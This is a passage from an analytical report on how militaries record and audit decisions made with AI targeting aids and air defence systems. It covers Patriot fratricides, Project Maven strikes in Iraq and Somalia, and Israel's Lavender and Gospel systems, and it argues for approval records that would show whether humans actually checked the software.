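- **Classification criteria.** The criteria in Patriot's computer covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. They were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The Board thought they should have been based on the known Iraqi threat.
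- **Rules of engagement.** The crew followed the rules, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. The rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.
- **Doctrine and training.** The Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training concentrated on generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. Had the crew waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

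The Board also listed "autonomous operation" as a factor, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that software chose the target. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had proper voice and data links.

Without this equipment, the crew lacked the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The Board thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise ZG710 as friendly, even without a working transponder. The lack of a link may also have contributed to the fifth factor, the battery's IFF procedures. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code as well as an encrypted one, but the battery had not loaded the unencrypted codes.

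The sixth factor was the Tornado's transponder. The Board concluded that it had a fault unknown to the crew, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not display. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the engagement. The last two factors were misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF and a route planned without considering the positions and range of the Patriot batteries.

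### What the missing link did to the evidence

Disconnected operation clearly limited what the battery's crew knew about nearby aircraft before they fired, but it seems to have had much less effect on the evidence available afterwards. The Board had the Tornado's accident data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. US Army investigators were working in parallel and shared information openly. The Board established that the Tornado was hit at 17,938 feet, that neither of the men aboard had tried to eject, and that the battery's encrypted interrogator had been working.

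This evidence survived because it did not depend on the data link. The battery's crew were alive to give statements, and the Tornado's recorder survived the missile and the crash. A working link might have given headquarters a second copy of what the battery saw, but the Board did not say that lacking one hindered its inquiry.

The published summary does not mention a recording from the battery. It describes what appeared on the screen but does not indicate whether that description came from stored data or the crew's memory. The difference matters because, on Vincennes, several trained people remembered a descent that never happened.

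The biggest gap concerned the transponder, as the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF challenge during the mission. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode successfully before the engines started. A British Rapier missile unit regularly checked the transponders of departing aircraft, and it neither reported ZG710 nor logged a fault. If the unit wrote down only faults, its log would look the same whether the Tornado had answered correctly or nobody had challenged it.

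A slower battery with perfect communications would have left that gap too, because the checking procedure did not require anyone to record a successful check. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a positive challenge and response between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning that works for every type of failure. If controllers record each check, the challenge and response would help later investigators as well as the pilots.

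The battery's isolation was also a supply problem. The army had put it into action before its equipment arrived, relying on its ability to fight alone. No enemy had jammed or destroyed its link. The battery was resilient in the sense that it could still fire, but it lacked the information it needed to choose the right targets.

### How long the findings took

In April 2003, less than two weeks after the loss of the Tornado, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) notes that the pilot was killed. CENTCOM released its findings in late 2004, more than a year and a half after the shootdown. The British summary on the Tornado had come out in May 2004, 14 months after that aircraft was lost.

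A delay in releasing an accident report can also delay the lessons drawn from it. The RAF Board recommended that British liaison officers at CENTCOM follow up on American actions once the US report on the Tornado appeared, so the follow-up had to wait for that report.

The speed of an engagement does not explain waits this long. The Vincennes inquiry finished in under seven weeks, including decoding tapes, holding hearings and three levels of senior review. But the Navy took far longer after December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later. Investigators found the incident entirely avoidable and cited rushed training, failed equipment and established patterns of miscommunication. The Navy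 published the investigation together with those of other accidents on the same deployment, which may explain part of the wait.

### Kuwait, 2026: three jets and no published explanation

At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti 'friendly fire', crews eject* (Jennings, 2026) reports that Kuwait's defence ministry was the first to announce the losses. Later that day, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM added that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and that the cause was under investigation.

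The statement left open whether the missiles came from the ground or from another aircraft, and officials do not appear to have published anything more specific since. On 3 March, anonymous sources familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). CENTCOM declined to comment.

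The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, published a similar account in which a single Kuwaiti jet fired three missiles and hit all three F-15Es. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed this account on 4 March. The defence news site The War Zone (2026) repeated the details but could not confirm them. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine wrote instead that the general consensus pointed to a Patriot battery operated by Kuwait, but it did not identify who shared that consensus.

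The account involving a fighter has better support. Video appears to show one F-15E spinning towards the ground without its vertical tail fins. A former Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested a shot from behind by a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead. The War Zone reasoned similarly but did not rule out a ground-launched missile. The two newsrooms may also have relied on some of the same anonymous sources, so their reports may not count as two independent confirmations.

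By 22 May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) was stating as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down the jets. Later sources are more cautious. The 5 October version of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) cites only CENTCOM's report of friendly fire and does not identify who fired. Toropin's Associated Press report of 6 December, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026), still attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses".

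None of these accounts contains evidence that a learned model contributed to the decision, though New Lines Magazine presented the incident as a warning about AI. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired, the investigation will mainly concern what the pilot saw, what controllers told the pilot, and whether the F-15Es answered an IFF challenge. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it was not clear whether the jets' transponders were on.

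Much of the evidence probably exists. The aircraft fell in an allied country, all six crew members can testify, and the forces that fired belong to a partner that has acknowledged the mistake. The most likely reasons the public doesn't know more are therefore that the investigation is unfinished or that one or both governments have decided not to publish, and neither results from the speed of the missiles.

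CENTCOM was more specific after an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Two days later it announced a preliminary assessment that another US aircraft had targeted the F-16 incorrectly, according to Slayton (2026), *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. That case involved only American forces, so CENTCOM had no ally to consult. On the day of the announcement, the Pentagon's chief spokesman said the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", so anyone searching its records for such cases will now need both terms.

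## Iraq, 2024: could the military say whether AI had been used?

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said later that month that AI had helped to find them. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in the Iraqi city of al-Qaim, and the US military eventually accepted that it had killed a civilian there. In 2026 journalists asked whether AI had contributed to his death. CENTCOM first replied that nothing indicated the use of AI, then that it could not tell whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. It could not, or would not, say whether software had helped to choose the target.

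### From a detection to a target

Project Maven began in 2017, when US analysts had far more drone video and satellite imagery than they could examine. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* explains that the project led to two separate tools. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs NGA Maven, which analyses images and video. The Maven Smart System lets commanders and their staff share many kinds of military data.

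NGA Maven relies on computer vision, software that recognises objects in pictures. People label vehicles, launchers and other objects in many images, and a model learns from these examples. The trained model then searches new images and produces detections, each giving an object's type and location. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, these detections feed into several other military platforms.

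The Maven Smart System combines feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text in a single display, according to *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the civilian-casualty monitor Airwars (Shabibi, 2026). If an officer sees a Maven detection beside a radar track and a written intelligence report, all pointing to the same building, there is no simple yes-or-no answer to whether AI chose the target.

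Officials describe the benefit mostly in terms of speed. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, NGA director Whitworth (2025) said a 20-person team at Fort Bragg in North Carolina had used both tools to match and even exceed the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people. Like The Space Review, he reported a cut from hours to minutes, but his example came from a single exercise. These figures measure staffing and time, not how often the detections were right.

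Whitworth added that Army leaders want units to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. He presented this as a goal, though Airwars later reported it as something Maven can already do. If a team of 20 shared that workload, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### More than 85 targets in half an hour

The February strikes were a response to a drone attack on 28 January that killed three American service members at a base in Jordan. CENTCOM (2024) said its forces had used more than 125 precision munitions against command centres, weapons stores and other sites belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and allied militias. According to official statements collected by Airwars, the aircraft attacked seven facilities, three in Iraq and four in Syria, over about 30 minutes. An unnamed American official said they also hit a few "dynamic targets"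 that appeared as the mission began, including drone launch sites.

Moore's account comes from Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, which reported that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 strikes. CENTCOM had tested Maven in exercises for a year and began using it in operations after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Moore stressed that Maven helped find possible targets but did not verify them or direct weapons at them, and that a person checked the result of every step involving AI. Her staff had also tried software that recommended weapons and the order of attack, but it often did worse than people.

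Moore's number matches CENTCOM's total for the night, so her statement appears to cover the strike at al-Qaim. This is not certain, because "more than 85" is inexact, planners may have added the dynamic targets without Maven, and helping to narrow down a list does not necessarily mean finding every target on it.

### The death at al-Qaim

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, includes an interview with al-Rawi's brother Anmar. Anmar said the strike hit a parked car a few metres from his brother, whose remains he had to identify. Most local sources said al-Rawi did not belong to an armed group, but one social media post listed him among a militia brigade's dead. Airwars therefore counted him only in the upper estimate of civilian deaths in its incident file.

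The military reached its own conclusion without visiting the site or interviewing witnesses. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) lists one man killed at al-Qaim that night. Assessors had a clear view of the strike from airborne sensors and also used imagery, intelligence reports, public sources and information from Iraq's foreign ministry. The report does not name the man, but Airwars identified him as al-Rawi and obtained a condolence letter the department addressed to his elder brother in January 2025. The letter did not mention the circumstances of the strike.

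Even the official count of the dead is inconsistent. The *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024) from CJTF-OIR, the American-led task force in Iraq and Syria, attributes two civilian deaths to the strikes of 2 February. It lists al-Qaim and the Syrian town of al-Mayadeen under one case number, without separate death counts. The annual report, published about three months later, lists only the death at al-Qaim. For a December 2023 strike in Babylon province, the quarterly report lists one dead and two injured, while the annual report lists two dead and one injured.

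### CENTCOM's two answers

Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. The spokesperson first said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", and then that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore described. *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* quotes an expert who told The Independent that this raised "every red flag I can think of".

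Airwars called the answers apparently contradictory, but both could be true if the file on the strike doesn't record whether AI was used. Investigators who don't check how a target was found will see no indication of AI, even if Maven detected the target. The first answer is therefore weak evidence that people found the target without AI.

Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments, many of them released to The New York Times in 2022, and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. Some of the older assessments may concern strikes that predate Maven. Under the Pentagon's current instruction, from December 2023, an assessment should "identify and document the causes of civilian harm". A false detection that led to a strike would be one of those causes, so assessors already have grounds to ask about it.

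### Why CENTCOM might not have known

CENTCOM may never have recorded where each target came from. It had been using Maven in operations for less than four months, and Moore described an immediate shift to a much higher tempo after 7 October. Staff adopting a tool that quickly could easily have neglected to add a field for it to their targeting forms.

Alternatively, Maven's detections and the strike file may both exist with nothing to connect them. The task force gave the case a number, 3344, and published map coordinates for it. If NGA kept the detections, an analyst with access could search them for those coordinates in the days before the strike. A match would show that Maven had marked something there, though it would not prove that anyone had relied on it. If both records exist, "no way of knowing" meant that nobody had done this search.

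It is also possible that the spokesperson had no access to the answer. The spokesperson represented the campaign against Islamic State, while Moore worked at CENTCOM's headquarters in Florida and Airwars traced the targeting to the Army formation at Fort Bragg. Whitworth said that Maven runs across three security domains, or networks with different levels of classification. Shabibi writes that the number of American strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified. That might mean somebody has counted them, although governments also classify figures that nobody has calculated.

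The quotation does not show which of these explanations is right. The spokesperson was talking about one strike and one list, which is narrower than Airwars' summary that the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning.

The speed of the strikes does not explain the uncertainty well. Planners had five days between the attack in Jordan and the American response, and CENTCOM gave its answers two years later. Speed could matter if the car at al-Qaim was a dynamic target, but nothing public shows whether it was, or even whether the aircraft meant to hit the car. If the target was on a prepared list, poor specification or secrecy is a more likely cause. If Maven was introduced too hastily for anyone to design a record, the pace of adoption also contributed.

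A reviewer would have good reason to ask whether AI had been used, because Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain like that of western Iraq, where al-Qaim lies. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it means the share of real objects that Maven found or the share of its detections that were correct.

### A label for machine-made intelligence

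NGA has since shown that it can mark the use of AI automatically. In June 2025 Whitworth announced a standard template, labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), for intelligence products that no person has touched. Breaking Defense reported that the template includes a matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product, or both. Software fills in the details for each product, so labeling should take almost none of an analyst's time. NGA would not release the template or its full text.

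Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know when they were reading machine-generated work, so that they could judge the risk and ask questions. But neither he nor NGA has said publicly that the label stays on a product when it is added to the strike file.

The label could be lost at several points. An officer may copy the coordinates into a target proposal without the label. An analyst may check a detection and include it in a report, which is then no longer wholly machine-made. Detections can also pass directly into the Maven Smart System as data, without becoming a finished product. To preserve the link between a strike and the AI output behind it, the strike file would need to store an identifier for every detection and product that supported the target, along with the model version. Still, the label suggests that recording AI involvement need not slow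 anyone down.

However, a label in the strike file will help only if somebody keeps the file and reads it, and these later stages of record-keeping may be getting weaker. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported in July that the Pentagon had cut key civilian protection staff and scrapped a records database.

### Barisha, 2019: a detection disclosed seven years later

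In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published research on Maven's earlier use. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) begins with the October 2019 American raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer, Barakat, was travelling home from an olive press with two friends. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

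The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

If Manson's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the commander judged whether the people in it were a threat. A log of the detection alone would therefore miss the most important part of the decision. Investigators would also need to know what the commander was told about the vehicle, how long the commander had to consider it, and whether anyone tried to establish who was inside.

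The Barisha raid is also relevant to the al-Rawi case because someone was able to connect Maven to a particular strike years later. The raid was exceptionally prominent, and the people involved may have remembered Maven's role. Still, it shows that people inside the military can know AI's role in a strike long before anyone outside learns of it.

### Somalia before and after Maven

According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures. The last row of the table shows deaths per strike.

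| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more frequent bombing and 19 reflect deadlier strikes. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 of 64 to about 31 of 153, but chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in four.

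The counts are based on local reporting. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, gathered much of the information for the years before 2019. Airwars then added thousands of sources, mostly Somali news and social media, and mapped the strikes. It now gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. Shabibi's figure for just four years is higher, at 104, most likely because it includes alleged strikes for which American responsibility is less certain.

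Changes in American policy make it very hard to isolate Maven's effect. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without AI.

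The comparison is also harder because the new rules arrived about nine months before Maven. The "before" period therefore includes about 15 months under the strict rules and nine under the looser ones, while the "after" period falls entirely under the looser ones. Comparing only the last nine months of 2017 with 2018 would remove much of this problem but leave far fewer strikes to compare.

Shabibi acknowledges the other factors and fairly concludes only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data do not show that Maven increased harm either, although a tool designed to find more targets faster could plausibly do so even if each strike became more precise. Palantir told the journalists that its technology is critical to protecting civilians but gave no figures. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* argues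 more specifically that AI could make target vetting faster and more accurate, which would give commanders greater assurance about the risk to civilians. The Somalia data cannot test that argument because they do not show which strikes involved AI.

### What strike-level records would allow

If the military recorded the role of AI in every strike, researchers could compare strikes with and without Maven in the same country and months, under the same rules. Besides the usual contents of a decision record, they would need to know whether Maven found a target first or confirmed one already found. A log of the detections that officers rejected would be just as valuable, because it would show how often Maven was wrong and how often people noticed.

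The comparison could still mislead, because commanders might use Maven mainly for difficult targets, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. A study would also need nearly 700 strikes of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the share of harmful strikes from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5. Airwars lists only 302 declared American actions in Somalia since 2007, so researchers would have to pool records from Iraq, Syria and other campaigns. Pentagon analysts could do this while keeping the individual records classified, and publish only the totals.

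## Gaza: what an approval record shows when approval takes seconds

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used software to suggest bombing targets in Gaza faster than its analysts could find them on their own. Israeli soldiers have described AI's role in detail, which CENTCOM did not do after the strike at al-Qaim. The dispute is over how closely anyone checked the software's suggestions.

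Most of the reporting concerns the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which suggests buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which rates people. An Israeli intelligence official told The Washington Post, in an investigation republished by the NZ Herald, that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. That requirement would make both decision-support systems.

### From a rating to a strike

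*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. They said the Lavender system analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. The model learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looks for them in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar machine and gives examples of suspicious characteristics, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

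Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred from a 2023 lecture by another Unit 8200 officer that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". This method trains a model on confirmed examples of militants and a large group of people whose status nobody has established, without any confirmed examples of civilians. Developers can find out how often the model is wrong only by investigating some of its results.

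Officers choose the rating above which a person becomes a potential target. B., a senior officer quoted by Abraham, said they attacked at a lower threshold on days with too few targets. A broader definition of a Hamas operative included police and civil defence workers. B. said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak.

The Gospel combines estimates from many smaller algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks. The NZ Herald article says it produces coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* adds that it recommends attacks on the homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the targeting centre's AI generated 100 targets a day during the 2021 war, while staff had previously created about 50 a year. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to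 find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023, and that the military said AI had helped select many of them.

Several steps separated a high Lavender rating from a strike. An officer first checked the suggestion. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" then followed the person's phone and alerted staff when the phone reached the family home. Staff estimated how many civilians an attack would kill and chose a bomb. Five of +972 Magazine's sources said that the target file listed the expected number of civilian deaths, which an investigator could compare with the actual number.

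### The testimony about 20 seconds

B. told Abraham that he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the person was a man, usually by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. He said he had "zero added value as a human". The strike still depended on a separate examination of expected civilian deaths, so the 20 seconds covered only whether this was the right person.

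Abraham's sources said this practice began about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff investigated a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's suggestions and found that 90 per cent of the people had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

An error rate of 10 per cent would mean that 3,700 people on a list of 37,000 were wrongly marked. The real number could have been higher, because the sample measured accuracy at one threshold and officers kept moving the threshold. The same error rate would also mean that the list contained 33,300 militants, but +972 Magazine reported an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Members of Islamic Jihad may account for the difference, or the list may have been less accurate when it was longest.

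B. said the most common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or some other man. Checking for a man's voice could not catch this error.

The figure of 20 seconds comes from one anonymous officer, but *Signals in the Noise* presents it as the documented practice of "officers" in general. The Washington Post's sources, in the NZ Herald version of the story, said vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. The military cut this to one when the war began. At certain times the only requirement was that the target was male, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction.

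Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the same investigation in *What is Human in Judgment?* when they call reports of approval within seconds "likely incorrect". That is too strong, because the investigation contains evidence of both long reviews and almost empty ones. The fairest reading is that some officers spent only a few seconds reviewing junior suspects, mainly early in the war. Nobody outside the military knows how many approvals were that quick.

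### The military's account of its own reviews

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces the official denial. The military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it uses no AI system to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. A few days later, a military spokesman defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024).

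The denial that the software makes predictions is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture. The speaker described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his unit ranked the results and set the threshold. He also insisted that people made the final decisions.

The statement about independent examination is harder to judge. It concerns what the directives require, while the testimony concerns what officers did, so both can be true. If each target file lists the intelligence that the analyst consulted, military investigators could find out how often analysts followed the directive. They could also test +972 Magazine's report that staff worked to general limits such as "Collateral Damage 5", which authorised every strike expected to kill five civilians or fewer. Files that each contain their own reasoning about military advantage would support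 the official account, while thousands of files with only a number below the limit would undermine it.

The Israeli military has not opened its files to outsiders. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, acknowledges that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems, but concludes from the available evidence that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The public evidence is mostly anonymous testimony, partly because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel.

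Information was also lost as reports moved up the military chain of command. A former senior official told The Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish findings by human analysts from findings by AI. According to the NZ Herald article, an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but the commanders reading the report were not told that it was a prediction. The American label for machine-generated intelligence is meant to prevent this loss.

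### A log of 180 approvals

Suppose an officer reviews Lavender's suggestions for an hour, spends 20 seconds on each and approves them all. The log holds 180 entries, each with a target number, the officer's name, the time and the word "approved". An auditor who checks the log against the rules will find every approval valid. If one suggestion in ten is wrong, 18 of these people are not militants, and their entries look the same as the other 162.

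This is the fastest possible rate, not B.'s actual daily pace. If his "dozens" meant 60 targets a day, he spent 20 minutes on them.

The times in the log help somewhat, because nobody can read an intelligence file properly in 20 seconds. But an officer who spent the morning reading files and then approved them all in one batch would produce the same 20-second gaps. The auditor needs to know when the officer opened each file and what was in it.

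The absence of rejections is more revealing. If one suggestion in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, there is about a 4 per cent chance that 30 suggestions in a row are all correct. For 180 in a row, the chance is less than one in a hundred million. An officer who approves all 180 has almost certainly approved some wrong ones, however carefully the officer worked.

Speed explains more of the missing evidence here than it did at al-Qaim, because if B. never examined why Lavender had marked someone, he had no reasoning to record. But the enemy did not impose this speed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had a minute to decide because they believed a missile was coming at them. A man on Lavender's list could stay in the tracking program until he went home, which left time to check who was carrying his phone.

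Staffing was a weaker constraint than it seems. The NZ Herald article reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. On eight-hour shifts, they could have spent half an hour on each of 37,000 people in less than eight days. They had other work, and confirming that someone is a militant may take much longer than half an hour. Even so, the army could have chosen a review longer than 20 seconds but shorter than the old procedure. One of Abraham's sources defended the choice, saying that a junior militant did not justify the time and manpower. B. described constant pressure from superiors for more targets.

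### Experiments on automation bias

Officers might approve bad suggestions even with more time because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to software. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education in nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then usually gave an opinion, which was wrong half the time. Participants could then change their answers.

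In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the adviser was described as extensively tested. This is sensible when the description is true, but it suggests that an official accuracy figure of 90 per cent would make officers more likely to follow a system's advice.

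The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, a figure that probably overstates their distrust of AI. The researchers may have counted every easy round with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, since that would give a total close to the 516 cadet trials reported. A cadet who was already right and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

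Conditions in Gaza probably made automation bias stronger than it was among the cadets. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas B. started from Lavender's. The cadets could also check the AI's advice against a picture, and they soon had reason to distrust it because it was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) repeats an argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. This fits B.'s account that officers dropped their early checks once they saw that Lavender was usually right.

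The civilian study *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. The paper interprets the difference as over-reliance, but the difference is weak evidence of that, because the help did not make people less accurate where the AI was wrong.

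Explanations may not solve the problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which the AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, both right and wrong. The human-AI team was no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. If B.'s screen had explained why Lavender marked someone, he might therefore have become more confident without checking more carefully.

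These experiments show that the bias exists and that training and task design probably affect it, but they cannot be used to estimate an error rate for combat. The cadets answered ten questions for a tiny amount of course credit, and nobody has shown how they would behave on the fiftieth target of a night shift. The study also did not test people in B.'s state of mind. He told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and unaided judgement in those circumstances might also have been poor.

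### What would make an approval informative

An approval record is useful evidence that the officer checked if it would have looked different without a check. The table lists five entries that could show this difference and how staff could get around each one.

| Entry | What an investigator would learn | How staff could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence opened | Whether the officer saw the intelligence or only the rating | Opening files without reading them |
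| Time spent on each file | Whether there was time to read it | Leaving a file open during a break |
| Doubts | What worried the officer, and who answered | Stock phrases, or a blank |
| Alternatives rejected | Whether the officer considered that someone else had the phone, or that the strike could wait | Listing alternatives nobody took seriously |
| Rejection rate | Whether the officer ever disagrees with the software | Rejecting a few targets at random |

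An officer who rejects half of all suggestions might be rejecting good ones, so the rejection rate alone doesn't show how well the officer reviews them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends measuring both whether people catch the AI's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone. This requires cases with known answers. A targeting centre could add old, thoroughly investigated files to an officer's queue, provided the software blocks any strike on them.

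It would also help to follow the order of the West Point experiment and require officers to enter their own judgement from the intelligence before they see Lavender's rating. The record would then contain an opinion that the machine had not influenced, and auditors could see how often officers changed their minds. This measure would take the most time, because officers would have to examine every file. The model's internal scores belong in the record too, but they don't show what the officer did.

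### What a fuller record would cost

Software can log opened files, viewing times and rejections automatically, but the officer needs time to enter doubts and alternatives. If this takes ten seconds per target, an officer who spends 20 seconds on each will approve 120 an hour instead of 180, a drop of a third. For an officer who spends half an hour on each target, the same ten seconds add less than 1 per cent to the time. Recording doubts and alternatives therefore slows approval substantially only when the officer does hardly any checking.

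A bigger problem is that people fill in forms by habit. Staff in the Israeli target centre already had a checklist, and one told +972 Magazine that they worked quickly and felt judged by how many targets they generated. Under that pressure, people would soon learn to type "no doubts" in a compulsory box. Asking for written reasons on a random one in twenty approvals, and having a senior officer read them, would probably produce better answers and take less time, but it would still achieve little if commanders kept rewarding volume.

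Recording can also make people defensive. An officer who writes down a doubt and then approves a strike that kills a family has created evidence against himself, so he may leave the box blank and tell a colleague instead. Others may reject valid targets to protect themselves. Some extra caution would be welcome in a system with a known error rate of 10 per cent, but commanders would see militants escaping and might respond by no longer requiring the record.

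A record can also protect staff by showing who objected and who overruled them. It may also lead people to ask permission before they act. One of Abraham's sources said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision. A system that required a reason and a second signature for an addition that large would have delayed him by a few minutes and shown the decision to a superior.

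## Minab, 2026: reconstructing a mistaken strike planned at high tempo

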